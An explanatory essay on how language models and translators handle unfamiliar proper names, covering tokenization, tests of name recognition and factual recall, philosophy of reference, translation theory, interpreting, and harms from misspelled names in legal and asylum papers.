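# Should AI models abstain, transliterate or guess when they meet unfamiliar proper names?

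## Proper names and the ways they can be unfamiliar

A proper name picks out one particular person, place, organisation, work or event, called its bearer. Researchers in language processing call such a name a named entity. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and a growing share of machine translation, regularly encounter names that are rare in or absent from their training text. A model can copy such a name, convert it, look it up, guess or abstain. The best choice depends on the task and on what the model has failed to learn about the name.

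Take the Chinese sentence 林巧稚接生了五万多个婴儿. It states that a certain person delivered more than 50,000 babies. The person is an obstetrician who died in Beijing in 1983, famous in China and obscure to most English readers. An English translation could begin in any of these ways:

- "林巧稚 delivered…" is copying: the name stands exactly as in the source.
- "Lin Qiaozhi delivered…" is transliteration, which rewrites a name in another script by its letters or sounds. Here the rule is pinyin, the standard romanisation of Mandarin.
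- "Lin Qiaozhi delivered…" is also the established equivalent, the form by which English readers already know the bearer, if they know her at all.
- "Forest Clever-Childlike delivered…" is word-for-word translation of the three characters.
- "Lin Huiyin delivered…" is a guess, a specific rendering without adequate grounds. This one is a silent substitution: Lin Huiyin was a well-known architect, and nothing in the English warns the reader of the swap.
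- "[Unresolved name: 林巧稚] delivered…" is abstention. The model could also ask the user how to spell the name.

Two of the six outputs are identical, and readers can't tell whether a model converted the characters by rule, reproduced a spelling it had learned for this woman, or guessed correctly. The forms match because librarians file her under the pinyin spelling. *Lin, Qiaozhi*, her entry in VIAF, a shared database of library catalogues, lists it as the preferred form, with 12 alternates. But she also went by Lim Kha T'i, as *China Marks 100th Birthday of Chinese Gynecological Pioneer* (2001) notes. That form follows the speech of her native Xiamen, so no rule for Mandarin will produce it.

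Word-for-word translation is a hazard for the names of companies and works, which often consist of ordinary words, though it looks silly for a person's name. *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) gives the example of a question about a film's Rotten Tomatoes score. Korean readers know the review site by a transliteration of its English name, while the literal translation, 썩은 토마토, refers to spoiled fruit.

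### Rendering a name and answering questions about its bearer

A model needs an English form of the name to translate the sentence above, but it needs a fact about the woman to answer "Where did she study medicine?" People often call both of these "knowing" a name, although a model can succeed at either task and fail at the other.

A model can get from 林巧稚 to Lin Qiaozhi using only pinyin, so it can translate a sentence about the obstetrician perfectly without any information about her. Less obviously, a model that has information about an entity can still get its name wrong. In *CHILL at SemEval-2025 Task 2*, Lee, Ryu and colleagues (2025) built a system for a competition in translating sentences that contain named entities. The system retrieved information about each entity and added it to the model's prompt. This did not guarantee a correct rendering, so they had to add a loop in which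 the same model checks its draft for both the name and overall quality, then revises it.

The two tasks also call for different kinds of abstention. "I don't know who this is" is a good answer to a question about a stranger, but it is a poor reason to leave a gap in a translation, since translators routinely handle the names of people they don't know.

### Tokens, and why almost no word is strictly unknown

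A language model reads text as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are often parts of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into these tokens. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) illustrates the effect on names with Emily, which a tokenizer may keep whole, and Emilee, which it may cut into *Emi* and *lee*.

The model then does one thing repeatedly. Given all the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the next one; the program picks a token, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole name is therefore a product. For a name with tokens t₁, t₂ and t₃:

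P(name | context) = p(t₁ | context) × p(t₂ | context, t₁) × p(t₃ | context, t₁, t₂)

The model keeps generating tokens when a name is unfamiliar, and it writes "I don't know" only if those words are a likely enough continuation.

Older translation systems worked from a list of whole words. A name missing from the list was out-of-vocabulary input, and the system replaced it with a generic "unknown" symbol. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) describes how Sennrich and colleagues changed this in 2016 by borrowing a compression algorithm, byte pair encoding. The algorithm finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, merges the pair into a new symbol, and repeats. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces. Later versions start from the 256 possible byte values instead of letters, and they can encode any string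 because computers store all text as bytes. Vocabularies have also grown, from about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 to 262,000 in Gemma 3. *Bit-level BPE* (Moon, 2025) concludes that out-of-vocabulary input has largely disappeared from large models.

How often a tokenizer falls back on bytes depends on the script. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran 540 MB of public text in 33 languages through the tokenizer of Qwen3.8, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. They counted the tokens that were byte fragments of a character with no token of its own. These made up 0.003% of tokens in Russian, 0.44% in Chinese web text, 1.3% in Korean and 45% in Amharic. In Chinese, more than four fifths of the cases came from rare characters such as 祯, which appears in given names. The rates are specific to the tokenizer. In Hebrew, byte fragments make up only 0.22% of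 tokens with Qwen3.8 but 44% with MiniCPM5-2B, which has a smaller vocabulary.

The bytes are common. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the median fragment of this kind occurs about 19 million times per trillion tokens of training text. But the model has hardly seen these bytes in this order, which is nearly all that "unknown word" can mean in current models.

A name can also be unfamiliar to a model even when it has its own token. Tokenizers and models are often trained on different text, so a string can be in the vocabulary but hardly occur in the model's training data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents automatic ways to find such under-trained tokens, which can cause garbled or invented output.

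Tokenizers split most first names into several tokens. Nayeem and Rafiei ran 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register through 12 tokenizers. About 5% of the names (23,095) are a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 are a single token in all 12. Frequent and short names are more likely to be single tokens. But at equal frequency and length, names common among Black and Hispanic voters have less than half the odds of being a single token that names common among white voters have. It is harder to establish whether splitting itself does any harm, because a name that the tokenizer splits is usually also one that the model has seen less, and the researchers do not treat splitting as an isolated cause.

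### Three kinds of unfamiliarity

If nearly every name is encodable, "unfamiliar" has to mean something more specific. There are three things a model may have learned poorly or not at all:

- the string, meaning the written form itself;
- the bearer, meaning who or what the name picks out;
- the accepted foreign form, meaning what readers of the target language call that bearer.

They vary independently, as five test cases show.

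| Case | String | Bearer | Accepted foreign form |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare surname, such as 逄 (Pang) | unfamiliar | depends on the person | usually the plain romanisation |
| A private person called Zhang Wei | familiar | unfamiliar | the plain romanisation |
| A film released after training | usually familiar | unfamiliar | unfamiliar, if there is a local title |
| An invented name | unfamiliar | does not exist | does not exist |
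| A famous novel with an unlike foreign title | familiar | familiar | possibly unfamiliar |

The rare surname 逄 is mostly a spelling problem, because it looks almost the same as 逢 (Feng), a far more common character. A model that mistakes 逄 for 逢 gives the person a different family name in English, and someone who reads only the English can't notice the error.

Zhang Wei is the opposite case. The name is among the most common in China and any model can romanise it, so translating it carries almost no risk. Answering a question about a particular Zhang Wei is much riskier, because the training text is full of facts about other people with that name. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), a test of how many facts models hold, excludes names prone to this confusion. That makes the test cleaner, but users may still need to ask about people with such names.

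A new film may have a title made of everyday words, which does not show the model that anything is missing. Its distributor may have chosen a different title for each country, and a model whose training ended earlier cannot have learned any of them. The invented name is the easiest of the five to transliterate, and every factual claim about it is false, which is one reason researchers use invented names as stand-ins for rare ones. A model that can summarise the novel's plot and name its author may still translate the title literally, as with *The Catcher in the Rye*, which Italians know as *Il giovane Holden* ("young Holden").

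There is experimental evidence that the written form of a name matters even when the bearer stays the same. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) collected 601 pairs of names, each pair belonging to one person, such as a birth name and a pseudonym. Each name had an attested spelling in Latin letters and in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. They asked models whether the two names belonged to the same person, keeping the question fixed and changing only the script of the names. With the question in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, accepted 35.1% of the true pairs in Latin letters and 8.5% in Devanagari. It rejected more than 98% of the false pairs in either script.

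A good part of that gap comes from a bias towards answering "no" rather than from ignorance. When the researchers added one constant to the model's score for "yes", its balanced accuracy on Devanagari pairs (the average of its accuracy on true and on false pairs) rose from 0.525, near the chance level of 0.5, to 0.879. Most of the information had reached the model's output score, but the threshold was in the wrong place. Other models had different biases. Gemma-2-2b, for example, accepted nearly all the true pairs but also most of the false ones.

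In the same experiment, automatic romanisation cut the average Devanagari name from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4 without reliably improving results, but substituting the attested Latin spelling restored the Latin-script result almost exactly. This suggests that fine tokenization alone does not explain why models do badly on Devanagari names. The five automatic schemes produced the attested spelling for only 0.8–4.5% of the names. A model therefore has to learn most accepted forms separately, since a good transliteration rule will usually come close to the accepted form without matching it.

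Splitting a name into several tokens may matter more when a model has to reproduce a string than when it has to recognise a person. *Do Not Change Me* (2025) tested translation models on strings that should stay unchanged. For some models, such as OPUS and mBART, strings with more tokens were more likely to come out wrong, with parts translated, numbers changed or pieces repeated.

### Measuring recognition: NameRank

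Researchers can test whether a model recognises the bearer of a name by looking for internal signals of recognition or by asking it questions. The answers can be misleading, because a model may fail a single factual question despite having learned something else about the person, and a fluent answer to an open question may be made up.

In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, published in July, Li and Shi (2026) tried to avoid both problems with a score called NameRank. They asked 36 models an open question about what they knew of each of 4,685 people, tools, papers and other entities. Each prompt included a short clause on the bearer's role and field, to distinguish it from namesakes, and the instruction "If you do not recognize this entity, respond with 'unknown'." The models answered from memory, without web search.

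A further model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judges each answer against a reference text. It grants recognition only if the answer contains at least one specific fact that is true of this exact bearer, that nobody could easily guess, and that does not follow from the clause in the question. The score is the share of the panel that passes:

NameRank = (number of models that recognise the name) / 36

A score of 0.12 means that about four models recognised the person named. "Unknown", a vague answer and a confident biography of the wrong person all score zero.

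The control is a set of 45 invented entities with plausible roles and reference texts. Invented people and tools scored about 0.01. Invented papers scored 0.06, because a model can guess what a paper is about from a descriptive title. Almost any score clearly above these levels therefore reflects something the models learned in training. The entity accounts for 56% of the variation in verdicts, and the model for only 9%. The absolute scores are less reliable because they depend on the judge. When Li and Shi had a sample of answers judged again, GPT-5.1 counted 42% of them as recognition and Gemini counted 57%, though the groups of entities kept the same order.

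Nobel, Turing and Fields laureates all scored above 0.95. Named machine-learning methods averaged 0.92, open-source software projects 0.87, computer science faculty 0.55, ordinary published researchers 0.40, gold medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad 0.12, and people listed as authors on the GPT-5 system card 0.09. A human would not expect this order from how distinguished the bearers of the names are. In 7 of 10 pairs of a maker and a product, the product scored higher. For example, the software library Tianshou scored 0.78 and its creator, Jiayi Weng, 0.22. Li and Shi attribute the pattern to how much text contains each name, because people write about a tool without mentioning who made it.

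A person's real-world standing is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has learned about them. Citation counts and similar measures explain only about a fifth of the variation among researchers. Geography also matters, with computer science faculty averaging 0.64 in the United States, 0.33 in China and 0.26 in India. Li's earlier probes found that common East Asian surnames roughly halved recognition.

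Inviting models to answer "unknown" only partly worked. Among the answers that were not refusals, the judge credited 84,518 with recognition and found nothing to credit in the other 43,831, about a third of the total. The uncredited answers included both harmless generalities and invented biographies. Some models in the panel never refused.

A later training cutoff helps models recognise obscure people only a little. The DeepSeek-V3 technical report first made its contributors traceable as a group when it appeared in December 2024. Models trained before then recognised them at a rate of 0.01, and models trained afterwards at 0.12. Between the same two groups of models, recognition of long-established names rose by 0.35, presumably because newer models are better in general. Models learn little about a name that occurs once in a long list of contributors, even when the list is in their training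 text.

Li and Shi also tried simply asking models how well they know a name. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro compared entities two at a time and picked the one they had more facts about. In 684 comparisons between an invented entity and one the model had shown it knew, they picked the invented one only once. The self-reports were much less useful for comparing real names. Each model's ranking had almost no correlation with its own answers about entities it knew, but a correlation of about 0.9 with the rankings from the other two companies' models, so the models were in effect reporting how famous a name is.

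One correct fact about a name's bearer is enough to pass in NameRank, so a high score does not mean that a model's next claim about the bearer is reliable. NameRank also does not measure how well models render names. Translating the question into Chinese moved no group's score by more than 0.04, but the script of the name had a large effect in the Devanagari results.

### Facts a model has stored and facts it can recall

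Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) show in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that when a model fails to recognise a name, the facts are often still stored in the model. They tested 13 models, from Gemma 3 1B to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight responses to every question.

One test of whether a model has stored a fact, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, recreates the context in which the model probably encountered the fact. The model is given the source passage, cut off just before the answer, and has to complete it. In a second version, the passage ends with a direct question. The fact counts as stored, or "encoded", if more than half of the gradable responses to either version are correct.

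The model must recall the fact without seeing the passage. It gets two questions in the original direction (where did Oasis first play?) and two in reverse (which band first played at the Boardwalk?), and it must answer each of the four correctly more than half the time. The researchers ask the questions with and without "thinking", the intermediate text that many models produce before they answer.

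The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts without thinking, and 11–12% with thinking. The definitions widen this gap between storage and recall somewhat, since passing one of two tests is easier than passing four of four, but they don't create it. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored on the original-direction questions alone, and 74% on the reverse ones. The models had no particular trouble with the same reverse questions in multiple-choice form, where they could pick out names they could not produce.

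The rarity of a fact mostly affects recall. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth, but its direct recall of the stored facts fell from 84.6% to 63.3%. Increasing a model's size helps more with storage. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of facts not stored dropped from 85% to 23%, and recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

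A model that answers "unknown" may still have the fact stored. In models built for thinking, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recallable. If a minor novelist has a Wikipedia page, a model that abstains at the first attempt may be abstaining too soon, because more thinking or a little context could help it recall the answer. The same may be true of a translated book title that the model has encountered but does not recall when asked, although Calderon and colleagues did not test translation.

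Their facts all come from Wikipedia, however, and most named people and things have no page there. For facts that a model had not stored, thinking produced a correct answer only 5–20% of the time, and Calderon and colleagues warn that relying on such answers may promote hallucination, fluent output that neither the source nor the facts support. A model has almost certainly not stored facts about a private person called Zhang Wei, so thinking will not retrieve his job or birthplace. The model has to get them from the user or a search, or do without them.

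## Faithfulness and fluency in rendering a name

Faithfulness is agreement with the source. For a name, this mainly means that the rendering still refers to the same person, place or thing. Fluency is how naturally the output reads in the target language. A good translation usually has both, but sometimes the rendering of a name has only one.

Nord (2003), in *Proper Names in Translations for Children*, lists place names that differ from language to language. One is Munich, which is Monaco di Baviera in Italian, or Monaco for short. Suppose an Italian writes of an engineer in Munich, *Vive a Monaco da dieci anni*. An English translation could read:

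- "She has lived in Munich for ten years", which is faithful and fluent.
- "She has lived in Monaco for ten years", which is fluent and puts her in the wrong country.
- "She has lived in Monaco di Baviera for ten years", which is clumsy but leads to the right city.

The wrong version copies the Italian word letter for letter, so a rendering can match the source's spelling exactly and still be unfaithful.

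### The argument for putting faithfulness first

When a translator can't have both, there is a short argument for giving up fluency:

1. The main function of a name is to pick out its bearer.
2. A rendering that picks out someone else, or no one, fails in that function.
3. Smooth wording cannot make up for the failure.

John Stuart Mill held in *A System of Logic* (1843) that a proper name shows "what thing it is that we are talking about" but tells us nothing about that thing, as HandWiki's *Proper Name* (2022) quotes him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Names* (2008) recounts his example of Dartmouth, a town that could properly keep its name even if it did not lie at the mouth of the river Dart.

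Bertrand Russell and others thought that a name has descriptive content, so that "Aristotle" means something like "the teacher of Alexander the Great". Saul Kripke's objections to this view are useful to translators. Suppose a group of people believe only that Peano discovered the Peano axioms, which Dedekind in fact discovered. On the descriptive view, these people would be talking about Dedekind whenever they said "Peano", but they plainly are not. A translator who replaces an awkward name with a description of a famous deed likewise risks describing somebody else.

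Kripke also considers people who know only that Feynman is "a physicist". These people can still use his name to talk about him, even though the description fits thousands of others. On Kripke's account, they got the name from other speakers, in a chain that goes back to when Feynman was first given it. This is why a translator can pass on a stranger's name. "Lin Qiaozhi" continues the chain that leads to the obstetrician, but "Lin Huiyin" would refer to the architect because it belongs to a different chain.

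Smooth wording can make a wrong name more harmful because it gives the reader no reason to check. Gabriel Nicholas, a research fellow at the Center for Democracy & Technology, made this point about asylum applications in 2023 to Context, a news outlet of the Thomson Reuters Foundation. An applicant who speaks only one language cannot spot mistakes in the translation. Automatic scores for translation quality can also miss a wrong name in an otherwise good sentence.

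The second step needs a qualification, because "picks out" is ambiguous. An English article that prints 林巧稚 refers to the right woman, but a reader who knows no Chinese can't pronounce the name, remember it or recognise it in another article. Nord's criterion for names that only identify is to "make this identifying function work for the target audience". The copied characters only partly meet that standard, and the pinyin spelling does better. Fluency therefore helps somewhat even with identification, since readers can more easily find a person whose name they can read. Giving the wrong name is still a worse failure than copying the characters. A reader can paste 林巧稚 into a search engine and find the obstetrician, whereas a reader given "Lin Huiyin" will find an architect and probably stop searching.

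### Names with meaning, titles and nicknames

The claim that names mainly identify their bearers is weakest in fiction. Nord writes that names refer to one thing but have more than one function, and that we can assume a novelist had some intention behind every name. Spanish readers take Doña Perfecta as a description of the character. Lewis Carroll did the reverse in *Alice in Wonderland*, turning a description into a name by capitalizing "White Rabbit". This causes trouble for translators when "W. Rabbit" appears on the nameplate of the rabbit's house.

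Nord compared eight translations of *Alice in Wonderland* into five languages. The Brazilian translator changed Ada, a girl Alice knows, to Marina, and the cat Dinah to Mimi. Such substitutions would be serious errors in a news report, but readers of the novel can still identify the characters, because modern readers know Ada only as a character and the story makes clear who Marina is. One German translator, Enzensberger, replaced William the Conqueror with Napoleon in the passage the Mouse recites as the driest thing it knows, which is full of English earls. Nord thinks a translator can replace the earls too, since the point of the passage is its dryness, though readers will expect the new history to be true or at least consistent.

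A name in a medical record or a news story has to link to other documents, such as a patient's file or last week's article, and a substitute breaks that link. The argument for faithfulness applies fully to such names, but only loosely to the names of characters the text itself introduces.

Style is a good basis for choosing how to render a title when the options all identify the same person. Nord discusses a Spanish children's book about a circus ventriloquist, don Bepo, whom the German translation calls Herr Beppo. Both forms identify him, but *don* goes with a first name and *Herr* with a surname, and German circus performers typically have Italian stage names, so Nord would have preferred Don Beppo. With monarchs, however, the title can be part of what identifies them. Carlos I of Spain is Karl V. in German, where he is numbered among the Holy Roman Emperors, so a translator who keeps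 the Spanish number and writes Karl I. names a different ruler.

Word-for-word translation can also mislead readers when the name is a nickname. In French, *la Dame de fer* can mean Margaret Thatcher, but it is also a common nickname for the Eiffel Tower. If it is translated as "the Iron Lady", English readers will think of Thatcher.

### One bearer with several names

In most sentences, a name only identifies its bearer, so any accepted name for the same bearer works equally well. A catalogue can list the obstetrician as Lin Qiaozhi or Lim Kha T'i, and either would be accurate.

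Replacing a name with another name for the same thing can change whether a sentence about someone's beliefs is true. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" are both names for Venus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would accept that Homer believed the Morning Star was the Morning Star, but deny that he believed it was the Evening Star.

Kripke built a puzzle from this problem using two names that translators treat as equivalent. Pierre, a Frenchman who speaks only French, has heard about a city called Londres and says sincerely, "Londres est jolie." Later he moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without a dictionary, never realising that London is Londres. He now accepts "London is not pretty" and rejects "London is pretty", but still stands by his French sentence.

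Two plausible principles lead to a contradiction in Pierre's case. The first is that a sincere, reflective speaker believes what a sentence says if and only if he assents to it. The second concerns translation. *Kripke*, a handout by the philosopher Ted Sider, gives it in full: if a sentence expresses a truth in one language, any translation of it expresses a truth in the other. Pierre assents to *Londres est jolie*, so *Pierre croit que Londres est jolie* is true, and so is its translation, "Pierre believes that London is pretty". But he refuses to assent to "London is pretty", so the translation is also false.

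One reply, in *Translating Utterances, Reporting Beliefs*, is that a translator can render Pierre's exclamation as "London is pretty" without being committed to reporting his belief in those words, because people express their beliefs only roughly. His actual belief may be that the parts of London he has seen in pictures are pretty. The paper contrasts this with the philosopher Constantinescu's view that the solution lies in translation itself, which must preserve both what a speaker refers to and how they think of it.

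Translators have to notice sentences of this type, even if they don't settle the puzzle. "Pierre does not know that Londres is London" becomes nonsense if both names are translated as "London". Similarly, if a witness states that she knew Lin Qiaozhi and had never heard of Lim Kha T'i, a translator who uses one name for both makes her contradict herself. The form of the name is part of what the speaker is saying in such sentences, so a faithful translation has to keep both forms.

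### Adapting names to the reader or keeping them foreign

Translation theorists have long argued about how foreign a translation should feel, and names are one of the places where readers notice this most. In a lecture in Berlin on 24 June 1813, the German preacher and philosopher Friedrich Schleiermacher said that a translator either moves the reader towards the writer or moves the writer towards the reader. This is the best-known form of the choice, and Pym (1995), in *Schleiermacher and the Problem of Blendlinge*, calls the lecture a standard reference for later theories.

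Schleiermacher's *On the Different Methods of Translating* describes two methods. The first tries to give readers the experience of someone who knows the original language well but always feels that it is foreign. The second makes a Roman author write as he would have written had he been German. Schleiermacher thought that the second method turns the author into somebody else, and he favoured the first for great works of art. If we apply his reasoning to names, a character called Joséphine in a French novel should keep her name in translation.

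Nord gives the case for adapting names. A story set in the reader's own world lets a child identify with the characters, while an exotic setting may keep the child at a distance. Adapted names are also easier to pronounce. This matters most when a children's book is meant to teach a lesson.

Schleiermacher and Nord both warn against mixing methods. Schleiermacher expected that a translator who switched methods would fail to bring author and reader together at all. Nord gives the example of a Spanish comic strip about two brothers, Miguelito and Hugo. If a German translator leaves both names alone, Miguelito is obviously Spanish but Hugo looks German, and the family seems to come from two countries. The translator has to change one of the names so that readers still see the boys as brothers.

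Copying a name can also mislead because literary conventions differ. Max Aub's Spanish play *El puerto* is set in France, but its French characters have Spanish names such as Claudio and Josefina. Spanish readers are used to this, but German readers take a character's name as a clue to nationality. The German translator therefore had to change the names to Claude and Joséphine to keep the characters French.

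Non-fiction translators often mix the two approaches. Nord points out that German writes König Juan Carlos, keeping his Spanish name, but changes the Spanish queen Isabel to Isabella I, while Spanish turns Elizabeth II into Isabel II. She finds no strict logic in this, only a convention that translators use the target language's own form of a place name if there is one. Readers will also accept the foreign form if they can tell which place it means.

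Schleiermacher applied his rule against mixing only to scholarship and the arts. He set apart the language of business, where words are tied to objects and external facts. An invoice that mixes local and foreign place names may look untidy, but the goods will arrive if each name identifies the right place.

### What interpreters do with difficult names

Simultaneous interpreters translate while the speaker is still talking, so they have only a second or two to deal with an unfamiliar name. *Interpreting the Oscar Night on Italian TV* (Amato and Mack, 2011) lists proper names among the main difficulties researchers have identified in simultaneous interpreting. Names are hard to predict from context, and an interpreter who is trying to recall one has less attention for the next sentence.

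Live television gives a good idea of the results. In September 2022, interpreters for Al Jazeera, Sky News Arabic and France 24 put Charles III's first speeches as king into Arabic. For short names such as William they mostly used the Arabic spelling or sound, but they left out a great many, including easy ones like Britain. With longer descriptive names such as Silver Jubilee, they omitted or shortened more than half. Some of their choices were:

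| Name in the speech | What the Arabic audience heard | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Queen Elizabeth | the Queen | vaguer, but clear in context |
| Shakespeare | the poet William Shakespeare | clearer than the original |
| Church of Scotland | the church | the audience can't tell which church |
| New Palace | new buildings | no longer a name |
| Queen Consort | my special consultant | wrong |

"The Queen" loses almost nothing in a speech about Charles's late mother. "My special consultant" is the worst of the five renderings, although it is perfectly fluent. An interpreter who only half catches a name can often use a vaguer phrase that is still true, which is safer than a specific one that may be false.

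Korpal's *Omission in simultaneous interpreting as a deliberate act* describes some researchers who treat omissions as mistakes, or as a last resort under overload, and others who see them as conscious decisions. Both views can be accurate. Leaving out a name that the audience already has in mind is sensible editing, but an interpreter who drops one of four jubilees because there is no time to process it has lost information. In Bakti's *The development of interpreting competence* (2025), students working on dense passages resorted to omission, generalisation and mistranslation, so inexperienced interpreters do not always choose the safe option.

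The most reliable remedy seems to be help from another person. An interpreting journal's *Editorial* reports that Cristina Mazza, who studied numbers, concluded that the only strategy that seems to work is having the colleague in the booth write down names and figures. In a meeting or courtroom, an interpreter who speaks during the pauses can also ask the speaker to repeat or spell a name, but a television interpreter can't. A language model translating a document has far more time than any of these interpreters, and in a chat it can ask the user, so omission or approximation is harder to justify.

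### The author, the reader and the person named

The author, the reader and the person named may want different forms of a name. The author may care about its sound or meaning, or may have misspelled it on purpose. The reader wants a form that is easy to recognise. The person named may have an official or preferred spelling, and often has more at stake than the other two.

Christos Konstantinidis, a Greek masseur working in Germany, took this conflict to the European Court of Justice. When he married in Germany in 1983, the register gave his surname as Konstadinidis. In 1990 he asked the registry office to correct it to the spelling in his Greek passport. German law required the entry to follow his birth certificate, transliterated from the Greek letter by letter under an international standard. The authorities therefore proposed Hréstos Kónstantinidés, which was much worse than the original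 mistake.

The German government reasonably argued that a uniform standard gives a Greek name the same spelling in every country and lets officials convert it back into Greek. In that sense, the strange spelling was more faithful to the written source than the one he wanted. But it misrepresented the sound of his name, and his clients had known him as Christos Konstantinidis for eight years. He told the court that the spelling was, in Jacobs's words, an "insulting, unpronounceable parody of his name" (*Opinion of Mr Advocate General Jacobs*, 1992).

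Under the European Court of Justice's *Konstantinidis* (1993) ruling, a state may choose its own rules for converting names, but it breaks European law if it makes a person use, at work, a spelling that distorts the pronunciation and so creates a risk that potential clients will confuse him with somebody else. This test is close to faithfulness as defined above, because it depends on whether the name still identifies the person. The judges' view was narrower than that of Francis Jacobs, who advised the court and thought that nobody in this position should have to accept a spelling that seriously misrepresents the pronunciation, even without financial loss.

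This leaves out much of what people care about in their names. *The Importance of Being Earnest* (Dagilyte, Stasinopoulos and Łazowski, 2015) describes names as central to identity. It notes that the court in Luxembourg reasons from the internal market and EU citizenship, while the European Court of Human Rights treats a name as a matter of fundamental rights. Neither approach guarantees a person's preferred spelling. In Latvia, a woman's German surname, Mentzen, was spelled Mencena in her passport, and a Riga court dismissed her claim in March 2000 because the spelling followed the rules, according to the case record on Lexploria.

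A translator or a model can usually avoid such disputes by checking whether the person already has a spelling in the target script. Konstantinidis's passport showed how he spelled his name in Germany, which nobody could have worked out from the Greek letters alone. For a long-dead philosopher or a city, there is no passport to check, and the form readers know is normally the better choice.

### Harm in official papers

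Errors in names can do the most damage in asylum cases, where officials compare documents for contradictions. Ariel Koren, founder of the translators' group Respond Crisis Translation, told Context that her organisation had "countless examples" of machine translation errors in US asylum cases. The errors Context describes include names translated as months of the year.

Its most detailed case is that of a Brazilian man it calls Carlos, who cannot read and spent six months in immigration detention. He filled in his asylum papers with a voice recorder and a translation app, and had no way to check the result. Samara Zuza, who later worked on his case as a translator, said that the form sent to the court had the wrong names for his city and state, and reversed sentences. She believes that the errors led to the rejection of his first attempts to get out of detention. He got out in May 2020, after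 they began working together. Nobody has shown that the wrong place names in particular led to the rejections, and the app is older than today's language models.

Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* (2025) reports that authorities often deny applications because of "inconsistencies" that the translation created. Names are an obvious source of these, since a person whose name is spelled two ways can look like two people. Germany's asylum office, BAMF, has built a service that gives Arabic names a consistent Latin spelling, as its *Digitalising the asylum procedure* explains.

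Name errors also spread when later documents copy earlier ones. Many Afghans have a single personal name, while US visa forms call for a first name and a surname. Texas Standard interviewed Lomi Kriel, a reporter who had followed Afghans and Iraqis resettled in the United States after working with its military. Their visas put the personal name in the surname field and gave the first name as FNU, for "First Name Unknown". Green cards, driving licences, insurance policies and bank accounts then repeated FNU, and families ended up with the same first name and different surnames. ABC10 reported on an Afghan woman called Zulaikha, whose green card lists her as FNU Zulaikha.

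FNU began as a marker for missing information, much like "[Unresolved name: 林巧稚]" in a translation. It did harm because the form had no place for a person with one name, and because the next clerk or computer read the marker as a name. Kriel explained that to remove it, people have to petition a state court for a name change and then replace every other document one by one.

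## How models copy or translate a name

Around 2014, a neural translation system's vocabulary usually held the 30,000 to 80,000 most frequent words in the language, and the system wrote an "unknown" symbol for every other word. *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Sutskever and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a news sentence about an "ecotax portico", a road-toll gantry, in the French town of Pont-de-Buis. The paper's system produced a French translation with unknown symbols in place of the tax, the gantry and the town.

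Engineers first repaired such output after translation, then built copying into the model, and then stopped using whole words as the unit of text. Current language models usually have no separate copying component, but researchers have found parts inside them that copy text.

### Replacing the unknown symbol

Luong and colleagues had the system record where each unknown word came from:

1. Before training, a program called a word aligner goes through pairs of translated sentences and estimates which source word each target word corresponds to.
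2. In the target sentences, a marker replaces each unknown word. The marker carries an offset, which is the word's own position minus the position of its source word.
3. The translation system learns to write these markers as if they were ordinary words.
4. After translation, a simple program follows each marker back to its source word and looks that word up in a dictionary built from the alignments. If there is no entry, it copies the word unchanged.

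One of their test sentences reports fears that Renamo, a Mozambican movement, was abandoning a peace accord. The tenth word of the French draft was a marker with offset 3, which pointed to the seventh English word (10 − 3 = 7), so the program correctly copied "Mazanga", the name of the man quoted. Word 15 also had offset 3, which correctly pointed to "Renamo" at position 12. Word 16 had the same offset, which pointed to "was" at position 13 instead of "abandoning" at position 14. Because of this one-position error, the program copied both names correctly but got the verb wrong, producing *la Renamo était l'accord de paix de 1992* ("Renamo was the 1992 peace accord").

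The method raised translation quality by up to 2.8 points on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. On the 500 test sentences with the most rare words, the gain was 4.8 points. Without the alignments, when the program matched the first unknown word in the output to the first in the source, the second to the second, and so on, the gain was only 0.8 points.

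Copying works as a last resort between English and French, because a name such as Mazanga is spelled the same in both, but it fails between languages with different scripts. Li, Zhang and Zong (2016), in *Neural Name Translation Improves Neural Machine Translation*, tried the method on Chinese to English and gained an average of 1.3 points. They suspected that the automatic alignments were worse for this pair of languages. They also noted that the system translates the rest of the sentence without information about what the unknown word is. If a sentence says that Judy chases something "with" an unknown word, the Chinese translation depends on whether that word is a person joining the chase or part of a description of the thing chased.

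Their own system found the names in the source and replaced them with symbols for their type, such as "location 1". It translated the resulting sentence, while a second model translated each name character by character. This beat unknown-word replacement, and using both methods together brought the total gain to 2.9 points. But the second model got only 28 of 100 person names exactly right, or 48 when the system could use a table of known translations. One wrong letter counted as an error, so some of the wrong names were nearly right.

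### Copy networks

A copy network makes copying part of the model's own calculation. It builds on attention, which assigns a weight to every source word each time the model is about to write a word. The weights add up to 1, and a source word with a high weight has a large influence on the next output word. Some systems had already used attention in place of a word aligner. *Context-Dependent Word Representation for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) describes how a program can trace an unknown symbol to the source word with the highest weight. Copy networks treat the weights as probabilities of copying.

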